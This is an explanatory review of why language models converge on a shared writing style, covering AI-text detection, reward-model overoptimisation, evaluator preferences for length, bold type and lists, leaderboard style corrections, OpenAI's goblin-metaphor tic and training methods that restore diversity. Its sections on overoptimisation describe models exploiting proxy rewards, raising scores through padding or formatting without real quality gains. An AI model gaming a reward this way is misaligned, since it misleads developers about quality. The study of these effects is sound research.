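Language models differ in how often they use the em dash, which many people treat as a sign of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used it unusually often, while Meta's Llama models produced none in tens of thousands of words. The OpenAI and Anthropic models also differed greatly in how much they reduced their use of em dashes when instructed to. The paper links the habit to markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. On this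 account, models told to write prose drop the headings and bullets but keep the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation.

### Telling AI writing from human writing

Current models can distinguish AI text from human text with very few false alarms. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. It also flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that a commercial detector had classified as human, though some of these could be AI-written articles that the detector missed.

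Desai and colleagues also separated prose from ideas, and found that AI writing is recognisable even when the ideas are human. When people wrote up a model's ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the prose to a person every time. When a model wrote or edited prose based on a person's ideas, Fable 5.2 recognised the AI prose 81.2% of the time. Heavier edits would probably have raised this rate, since one dataset included texts in which the model had changed only about 2% of the words.

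A detector could succeed even if models don't all share one register, because it could learn the separate styles of GPT, Claude and Gemini and label text that matches any of them as AI. The overlapping word lists are more direct evidence of a shared register. Testing a detector on models from a company absent from its training data would also help, because it couldn't have learned that company's style in advance.

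### A shared register with individual accents

People who write in the same register also have individual habits that can identify them. Academic peer reviewers follow similar conventions, but Fable 5.2 identified the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Some of the clues may have been reviewers' favourite topics rather than their style.

GPT-4.1 mini used "emphasize" in about 5% of its English news endings, while people used it in 0.016% of theirs. If another model used it in 3%, both models would be far from people and fairly close to each other, but with enough text the difference would still help a classifier tell them apart.

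Near-perfect accuracy in telling models apart is evidence that their styles differ consistently, but not necessarily by much, because many small differences add up. Suppose one model has a certain habit in 60% of its answers and another has it in 40%. Someone who guesses from that habit alone will be right 60% of the time. If the models differ by the same amount on 25 unrelated habits, going with the majority of the clues gives the right answer about 85% of the time, and with 101 such habits, about 98%. This may be why Sun and colleagues were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they read the texts themselves, while their classifier was almost always right.

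Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on answers from Grok and ChatGPT, and it told them apart 97.7% of the time. They trained another classifier on five other models, including ChatGPT but not Grok. When it had to assign Grok's answers to one of those five, it chose ChatGPT for 82.8% of them. Grok's style was therefore closer to ChatGPT's than to the other four models', but still distinct enough to recognise.

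Word overlap gives a better idea of how large the differences are. On a standard scale from 0 to 1, two answers to the same request scored 0.660 on average when they came from the same model and 0.499 when they came from different models. Switching models therefore changes the wording considerably more than asking the same model again. The comparison includes no human answers, so it can't show whether two models differ more or less than two people do.

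*Machine Individuality* (2026) measures both what models have in common and how they differ, although it studies their judgements about words rather than their writing. Ten models rated words on 14 scales, and consensus among the models accounted for 32.1% of the variation in the ratings, the largest share. Each model also departed from the consensus in its own consistent way. The models' ratings matched people's only moderately, with average correlations of 0.48 to 0.67. Applying the same method to response style, with human writers included, would show how much of a model's style is common to all models and how much is its own.

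## Whether evaluators reward style itself

Models from different companies overuse some of the same words and constructions, possibly because evaluators reward them. An evaluator who prefers a long answer with bold headings may be responding to its content or to how it looks. The difference matters mainly when a developer trains a model on thousands of such choices, because a model can change its layout far more easily than it can improve its content.

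### How a sign of quality becomes a target

Suppose evaluators compare answers to questions about cooking, and the more thorough answer, which tends to be longer, usually wins. The data record which answer won but not why, so a reward model can predict the choices fairly well by giving longer answers higher rewards. During RLHF, some of the language model's answers are longer because they cover more, and others because they repeat themselves. Both kinds get higher rewards, so training makes both more probable. Length can then keep rising after the content has stopped improving, so it is no longer as good a guide to quality as it was in the original data.

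Overoptimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality rises with it. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert considers it unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward model only approximates what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of overoptimisation. Human judgements would have cost too much at the scale required, so the researchers used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

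For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a measures how fast real quality rises at first, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors erode that gain. The score peaks when d is a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a slower decline.

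Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the language model moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Ordinary random error can't explain why the gold score falls. If a proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so quality rises more slowly than expected but never declines. A decline requires another cause, for example a feature that accompanies quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones. The experiment explains the mechanism, but it doesn't show that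 style was responsible because it doesn't identify which features the models exploited.

The improvement achievable through optimisation grows slowly with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the improvement by about 41%. Their theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so it can't predict what happens when many answers share a rewarded feature such as bold type.

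### Retraining the reward model

Developers can respond to overoptimisation by collecting new judgements. Once a model has learned to pad its answers, evaluators can compare padded answers with concise ones, and developers can train a new reward model on those comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this process, again with a large reward model in place of human evaluators.

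Retraining the reward model helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at large distances. The best results came from training each new reward model on the data from all the rounds so far and restarting the language model from its SFT version each time. However, the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method the researchers tried.

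Restarting mattered because an overoptimised language model was hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the same model from round to round, its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the model had concentrated its probability on too few outputs to find better ones. They didn't measure the variety of the answers directly, and their language model had only 410 million parameters.

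The simulation also assumes that the gold model is right. If people prefer bold type, retraining on their choices will preserve that preference.

### Length

The best-documented preference is for long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained versions of LLaMA 7B with RLHF on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and automatically generated preferences for conversations (RLCD). To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide, compared those in the same band before and after training, and counted any gain within bands as unrelated to length.

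| Preferences | Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | Share of reward gain due to length | Win rate of RLHF over SFT | Win rate with a reward for length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a target length. The formula did not measure correctness, relevance or clarity, yet models trained with it did about as well against the SFT model as those trained with a real reward model.

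The 98% figure is less certain than it looks, because few WebGPT answers had similar lengths before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was about 85%. Language models judged the win rates and may favour length themselves, but such a preference can't fully explain the length formula's success. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text than training on the formula (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of comparisons against ordinary SFT answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stopped the model from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it had to write more descriptively.

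Removing the preference for length from the data was difficult. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Much of what it had learned about those choices was therefore tied to length. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation.

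### Bold type, lists and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested layout more directly in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took answers that contained a feature such as bold type, removed the feature, and had seven automatic evaluators compare the two versions. The table shows how often each evaluator chose the version with the feature, across 200 pairs per feature, with ties counted as half a win.

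| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

Six of the seven evaluators preferred bold type, usually by a wide margin, but they disagreed about emoji. Training against these evaluators would therefore push most models towards bold type, but whether a model used more or fewer emoji would depend on the evaluator. The preferences in the table may not all be superficial, since bold type and lists can make an answer easier to read.

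A reward model can learn to prefer a format from very little data. Researchers removed all pairs containing lists from a preference dataset, and a reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the list version always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A developer could easily overlook a few hundred such pairs in a large dataset.

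The assistant version of Llama 3 8B already used bold type and lists often, and DPO training increased both, even when the preference pairs came from the reward model with no added bias. Removing biased pairs from the preference data was therefore not enough to prevent the increase. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to reduce several biases, preferred lists more strongly than FsfairX did.

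People share some of GPT-4's preferences. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. In a different dataset judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that people also tend to favour bold type and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4, and don't share its preference for emoji and links. These comparisons use naturally occurring answers, which can differ in content as well as style, so some of the preference may be for better content.

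### Corrections on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes, so a model with an attractive style could rank above a more capable one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction. The rankings already used a Bradley–Terry model to calculate each language model's strength, and the correction added terms for differences between responses in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The calculation could then attribute part of a win to style.

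For each feature, the correction divides the difference between the two answers by their total. A 20-token difference in length is therefore about 0.02 (20/1,020) for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and about 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. After putting the features on a common scale, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. The layout coefficients were larger without the length term, which suggests that some of the apparent preference for lists and bold type is a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

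The correction lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. It may also have removed some credit for real quality. Longer answers can be better, as when a model explains its reasoning, and a regression on existing votes can't fully separate the effect of length from that of quality.

GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold type in 89.5% of pairs, but the coefficient for bold type in the site's votes is only 0.019. The win rate measures how consistent a preference is, while the coefficient measures its weight relative to other differences between the answers. GPT-4 Turbo chose between answers that differed only in layout, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every pair. Voters on the site compare answers that differ in many ways, and they may also care less about bold type.

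Training can greatly amplify a mild preference, as in the river example. A difference of 0.249 in reward means that evaluators choose the longer answer about 56% of the time. But if a model starts with an even split between long and short answers, training it to the optimum at a beta of 0.1 makes about 92% of its answers long.

Leaderboards have since extended these corrections. In April 2025, the site, by then called LMArena, added emoji and emotional tone to the features it could correct for, according to *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard judged by a language model, has a version that corrects for length. Scale's Showdown leaderboard accounts for length, layout and loading time, as the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) explains. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the influence of style on votes stayed fairly stable from April to July 2025.

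In 2026 the site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the style correction. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has used the uncorrected version by default since August 2025, because style affects votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 Arena began correcting for two further biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena doesn't explain the second bias, but one possible reason is that an answer in a matching style reads more naturally as a continuation.

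These corrections change only how the site ranks models, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still rewards length. Companies also have a reason to optimise for the votes themselves. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena didn't explain in that statement how Meta had customised the model, so the statement isn't evidence that style alone raised the score.

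### Equally good answers with unequal scores

Evaluators can also narrow a model's answers without preferring any recognisable style. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements to test how well automatic evaluators handle requests with many good answers. For each of 50 requests, people rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers. Every answer and every pair received 25 judgements, which measure disagreement much better than the three or so typical of preference datasets.

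The researchers compared average human judgements with scores from six leading reward models, four language model judges and 56 other language models, whose scores were based on the probability they assigned to each answer. All three kinds of score matched the human judgements less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. They argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people consider equally good on average, which leads training to overvalue one of them.

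Some of the lower agreement would appear even if evaluators were equally accurate on every answer. When people rate a set of answers almost equally, the same amount of evaluator error produces a lower correlation because the human ratings vary less. For example, an evaluator whose scores are the average human rating plus random error might correlate with human ratings at 0.7. In a subset where the standard deviation of the human ratings is half as large, the correlation would fall to about 0.44 with the same amount of error. Some of the groups with high disagreement were also small, with between 15 and 120 of the 750 rated answers. The study is therefore better evidence that evaluators are unreliable for choosing between answers people rate similarly than that they become less accurate on those answers.

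Unreliable scoring of answers that are nearly equal in quality is enough to narrow a model's style during training. Suppose people like ten metaphors about time equally, the reference model uses them equally often, and the reward model's scores for them vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2. At a beta of 0.1, with a typical spread of scores, the optimal policy would use the highest-scoring metaphor in about 57% of answers, even though it is no better than the other nine. The effective number of metaphors would fall from 10 to about 3.8.

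Such reward-model errors would make each model's responses repetitive, but wouldn't necessarily make different models alike. If two companies' reward models made independent errors, they would rank the same option first only one time in ten. They would agree much more often if they used the same judge, or if their errors had a common source such as typicality bias, the preference for familiar text.

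### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest case of a company tracing a stylistic habit to a particular reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed because users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher asked to include the two words in a check of its verbal habits.

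The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures. OpenAI then found that these were concentrated in answers from "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

That concentration could have come from Nerdy's instructions alone, which were to be playful and acknowledge the strangeness of the world. More direct evidence that a reward contributed comes from the training data. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher.

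The reward was meant to encourage playful writing, and goblins presumably appeared in such writing. Training then made mentions of goblins more frequent, much as rewarding thorough answers can make them longer. Many people value length to some degree, however, whereas nobody at OpenAI had set out to reward goblins.

The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common in those answers, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The company suspects a feedback loop, in which the model's own answers containing creature words became SFT examples for later training. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most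 mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and even without the Nerdy personality it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added a stopgap instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

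The account gives percentages and proportions but no absolute rates, so readers can't tell how often an ordinary user saw goblins mentioned. A rise of 175% could mean going from 4 answers in a million to 11, or from 4 in a hundred to 11. The evidence that the habit spread has the same problem. If goblins rose from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.03% of other answers, both rates would have tripled, but few people would notice the second change.

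OpenAI also doesn't report how much higher the reward scored answers that mentioned creatures, how many datasets it examined, or the results of training the same model without the reward. Comparing models trained with and without the reward would show how much of the habit it caused and how much came from Nerdy's instructions or older training data. Still, OpenAI could inspect the reward and track the words during training, which outsiders studying "delve" or the em dash could not.

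### Private rewards and shared tastes

OpenAI's goblin reward made several of its models alike. If other companies' models had no similar reward, it also made OpenAI's models easier to tell apart from theirs. If many companies rewarded length or bold type, however, their models would all tend to write longer responses or use more bold type. Reward training can therefore produce both the habits that identify a particular model and the common habits that identify AI writing in general.

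Measures of variety should compare answers to different requests as well as repeated answers to the same request. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 90% of its answers, then starts using a goblin metaphor in a fifth of them. Its metaphors about time become more varied and less like those of rival models. But if it also uses goblins to describe doubt, tax returns and faulty code, its answers to different requests become more alike. A study of repeated answers to one request would detect only the increase in variety.

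A stylistic habit in OpenAI's models can spread to other developers' models if those developers train on OpenAI's answers or use its models as judges. OpenAI's account has no figures for other companies' models, so it doesn't show whether the habit of mentioning goblins spread to them. Counting creature words in answers from successive versions of several companies' models would be an easy way to find out, because ordinary answers rarely mention goblins and an increase would stand out.

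## Whether variety can be restored by prompting or needs retraining

A model that compares time to a river in 99.6% of its answers can still compare it to a pickpocket. Users may be able to get such rare answers by changing a request's wording or settings, or developers may have to retrain the model. Jiang and colleagues argue for changes in training after finding that a special sampling method did little to vary the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this was a poor test and that rewording the request increases measured variety.

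### Changing how words are sampled

Sampling settings control how a program draws each token from the model's probabilities. A temperature above 1 gives rare tokens a better chance, but it also makes nonsense more likely. Min-p sampling limits this by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability.

With the temperature at 2 and the min-p fraction at 0.1, Jiang and colleagues found fewer pairs of answers with a similarity above 0.9, but 81% still scored above 0.7. In the version of their paper that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, Jiang and colleagues concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". In another version, they put it more mildly, calling training "another crucial component" alongside sampling methods. Their main reason, which doesn't depend on the min-p result, is that sampling methods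 leave users to find the right settings, whereas a retrained model could give varied answers by default.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence about other methods or prompts, and that Jiang and colleagues never showed that a change in training would work. They also doubt that min-p increases variety. Schaeffer had earlier led a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers, who had left a third of the scores out of their first evaluation. Neither of the developers' two human studies showed an advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. The reanalysis isn't independent of this critique, but the developers who collected the ratings had good reason to want min-p to succeed.

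The river example shows how min-p can fail. Suppose the model chooses between "river" and "pickpocket" as a single token, with odds of 223 to 1 in favour of "river". A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, reducing them to about 15 to 1, so "pickpocket" would be about 6% of answers. But "pickpocket" is still less than a tenth as likely as "river", so min-p discards it and the model always answers "river".

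### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", using time and eleven other topics. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, and another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. A third told it to work out what most language models would write and then choose something else. They collected 50 answers per topic and wording from each of 15 deployed models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

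One of their measures, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the answers' embeddings vary in. They also had a language model assign each answer one core idea. The effective ranks in the table are for the poet prompt, and the other rows cover the strongest rewordings.

| Measure | Plain request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model, on average | 17.4 | 28.9 |
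| Effective rank of all 15 models' answers together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Leading idea's share of answers with a clear idea | 48% | 34–35% |
| Leading idea's share of all answers | 39% | 18–20% |
| Answers with no clear idea | 20% | 39–45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.97–3.99 |

The embeddings clearly spread out, and longer answers can't explain this, because the wording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers. The evidence on ideas is weaker. The small rise in the effective number of ideas could easily be due to chance. The leading idea's share of all answers fell, but the share that the labeller couldn't classify rose by about as much. If most of those unclassified answers were obscure versions of the leading idea, the apparent gain would largely disappear.

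Rewording also did less to separate the models from one another. The effective rank of the 15 models' average answers rose only from 6.47 to 8.14, and the average distance between them didn't reliably increase. The gains came mainly from more varied answers within each model. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test quality, so some of the startling metaphors may be bad.

### Stories that stay alike

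Two common remedies, asking for different stories and using several models, did little to make stories more varied. D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing stories for the same prompt. Each model saw all the earlier stories from its group and had to write one as different from them as possible. One group contained Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each model's stories became less like its own earlier ones, but the models' stories were still much closer to one another than to human stories.

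This result doesn't rule out a real gain in variety, because the judge only decided which of two stories was closer to a third. Suppose models' stories lie between −1 and 1 on a line and a person's story lies at 8. If the instruction spread the models' stories to between −2 and 2, they would be twice as varied, but the human story would still never be the closer one. The judge was also a small model that agreed with human annotators 77% of the time.

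D K and Hatzel tested temperature only on three Olmo 3 7B checkpoints. When they raised it from 0.2 to 1.0, the rate at which the judge matched the SFT checkpoint's stories with each other fell from 99.2% to 76.9%. The change had little effect on the preference-trained checkpoints, and changing top-p, which cuts off unlikely tokens, had no consistent effect on any of the three. They tested no temperature above 1.0, a common default, so the experiment shows that lowering the temperature hardly matters for the preference-trained checkpoints, but not what raising it further would do. In Fortier and colleagues' SFT experiment, a slightly higher temperature weakened the favourite metaphors but didn't replace them.

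### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks the model for five responses at once, each with a numerical probability. The user can also ask for only unlikely responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

Their explanation is that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any request. If the user asks for one joke, the model gives the most typical joke. If the user asks for several jokes with their probabilities, the most typical reply is a range of jokes, which can resemble the range learned in pretraining. An application that needs only one answer can draw it at random according to the stated probabilities. If the model gave the river metaphor a probability of 40%, users would see it in 40% of answers rather than nearly all.

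Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking models to name a US state. When prompted in the ordinary way, the models repeatedly answered California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for each state, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of state names in a large collection of pretraining text (KL divergence of 0.12).

On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity of meaning as ordinary requests. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. It did not reduce factual accuracy or safety, although quality falls if the user asks for too many responses at once. The tests included the deployed models GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. More capable models gained more.

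The probabilities in verbalized sampling may not matter. A model that writes five answers in one reply can avoid repeating earlier ones even if it gives no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling beat plain lists in creative writing, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better than asking for all the answers in one list. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with a plain list and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Both findings may be right for their own tasks, since listing items such as state names is very different from writing poems.

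Someone who wants several ideas can ask for a list, which takes little effort and already works on large models. The list may not include ideas that other models lack. If every company's model reproduced the same pretraining distribution, each would give varied responses, but consulting a second model would add little variety.

Prompting also leaves the default unchanged, so someone who types only "Write a metaphor about time" will still usually get time compared to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies could add the extra instructions themselves, without showing them to users. That would remove the burden that worried Jiang and colleagues, but the company would have to recognise which requests benefit, since few people want startling imagery in a condolence letter.

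### Giving good answers equal probability

Retraining can change the distribution the model is trained to reach. As shown earlier, the optimal model under a KL penalty favours answers that have higher rewards or were already common in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues correct for both effects with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The method chooses a good answer that is common in the reference model as an anchor, then adjusts the rewards of the other good answers so that they are all as likely as the anchor at the optimum.

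The adjustment follows from the formula for the odds of two answers. The odds are even when

r(rare answer) = r(anchor) + beta × log(q(anchor) / q(rare answer))

where q is the probability under the reference model. Suppose the river and the pickpocket both have a reward of 1, the reference model splits 60/40 between them, and beta is 0.1. The logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.405, so MARA raises the pickpocket's reward to 1.041. Its higher reward then exactly offsets its lower starting probability, and the optimum is 50/50. For a valid solution method that starts out 24 times rarer than the familiar one, the bonus is 0.32.

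Even if evaluators slightly prefer the river metaphor and its original reward is 0.5 higher, MARA sets the pickpocket metaphor's reward 0.041 above the river's, provided that both answers count as good. MARA therefore does not preserve preferences among good answers, and the result depends on the threshold the developer chooses. A low threshold would make mediocre metaphors as common as excellent ones.

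Even when every good answer is equally likely, ideas that can be worded in more ways appear more often. If the model can express the river in 90 good sentences and the pickpocket in 10, the river gets 90% of the answers. For open-ended writing, MARA's target may therefore restore wording more than ideas. GX-Chen and colleagues report greater diversity with no loss of quality on language tasks and in molecule design. However, the Qwen models in their integer and chat experiments had three billion parameters or fewer. Ordinary training had also removed little variety in the chat experiment, so there was little to restore.

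Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, also change the target, to the most evenly spread distribution whose average reward is at least as high as that of RLHF. In one version, the optimum raises each reference probability to a power below 1, which is the opposite of what typicality bias does. With a power of 0.5 and equal rewards, a 60/40 split becomes 55/45.

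The method gave more varied answers than RLHF in wording, meaning and sentence structure on four models with one to eight billion parameters. Pan and colleagues report no loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4o. Results for an older method in the same comparison suggest that findings from one model may not hold for others. That method increased variety in most cases but gave the least varied answers of all on Llama 3.1 8B, and on two Llama models its answers were worse than those of the untrained version.

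In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to match a reward-weighted distribution over each group of its own attempts. On hard optimisation problems, their measure of solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. This suggests that the model explored more widely, but it isn't evidence about the variety of metaphors or stories.

### Paying more for rare outcomes

Sinha and colleagues' method, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the share of the current group that has the same outcome. This raises the reward for rare outcomes more than for common ones.

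Suppose a model writes ten metaphors, eight about rivers and two about pickpockets, and each earns a reward of 1. Ordinary group-based training compares each reward with the group's average, so equal rewards change nothing. Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by that kind of metaphor's share of the group, giving each river metaphor 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each pickpocket metaphor 1/0.2 = 5. The group's average is now 2, so river metaphors score 0.75 below average and pickpocket metaphors 3 above. Training therefore makes pickpocket metaphors more likely and river metaphors less likely. Once the group contains five of each, every metaphor earns 2 and training no longer favours either kind.

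If the rewards differ, the model learns to give each answer a probability proportional to its reward. A river metaphor with a reward of 1 and a pickpocket metaphor with a reward of 0.5 would end up with probabilities of 67% and 33%, whereas ordinary training would make the river nearly certain. But ten poor metaphors with a reward of 0.1 each would together be as common as the river. The method therefore protects quality only if bad answers have rewards close to zero, and many reward models don't score on such a scale.

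The developer also has to decide which answers count as the same outcome. If every differently worded sentence is its own outcome, ten different sentences each make up a tenth of the group. Their rewards are then all multiplied by the same amount, so the scaling doesn't favour rarer ideas. To restore variety of ideas, the developer would need a reliable way to sort metaphors by idea during training.

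Sinha and colleagues tested their method on tasks where outcomes are easy to define, unlike asking a deployed assistant for a story. In a two-dimensional grid with several equally good endpoints, ordinary training concentrated on one, while their method reached them all and cut the error against the ideal distribution by about 90%. With four dimensions, it cut the error by only 29%. They also report less collapse in generating hypotheses and molecules, with performance at least as good.

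### Rare pairs and numbered roles

Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) change the preference pairs instead of the reward. Their method, DivPO, samples several answers to a request and chooses a rare, high-quality one as the preferred answer and a common, low-quality one as the rejected answer, then trains on these pairs with DPO. For example, if several sampled metaphors used a river and one used a pickpocket, and all were good enough, DivPO would choose the pickpocket as the preferred answer.

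*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares DivPO with a new method called MoDA, which trains one model to answer differently in different numbered roles. During training, the model answers each request six times, with instructions from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". A reward model scores each answer's quality, and an answer that passes a threshold also earns a reward for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. The threshold depends on how well the untrained model did on the same request. Without a role, the trained model gives a single answer as usual.

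The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Both diversity measures are averages over four sets of tasks in creative writing and scientific ideas. NoveltyBench is one of the creative sets. General ability is the average score on seven standard tests.

| Version | Embedding distance | Classifier's diversity score | Quality on NoveltyBench | General ability |
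|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, before | 0.164 | 0.427 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| No reasoning, DivPO | 0.271 | 0.453 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| No reasoning, MoDA | 0.419 | 0.482 | 5.47 | 73.2% |
| Reasoning, before | 0.174 | 0.438 | 4.90 | 75.8% |
| Reasoning, DivPO | 0.218 | 0.448 | 5.06 | 71.7% |
| Reasoning, MoDA | 0.695 | 0.552 | 3.39 | 76.8% |

MoDA's largest gains are in embedding distance, the kind of measure it was trained to increase. Without reasoning, embedding distance rose by 155%, but the score from a separate classifier, which judges whether answers differ in meaning, rose by only 13%. With reasoning, embedding distance rose most, but quality on NoveltyBench fell by almost a third. Applying MoDA to GLM-4-9B also lowered this quality score, from 4.14 to 2.70. DivPO increased variety less, and the version with reasoning lost general ability.

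Some of the new variety is in the answers themselves. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the original model named 18 different shades and MoDA named 40. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles each named a different book, but four of the titles were similar. Three began with "The Night", and another was *The Midnight Library*. Some of the books were also less obvious fits for the request.

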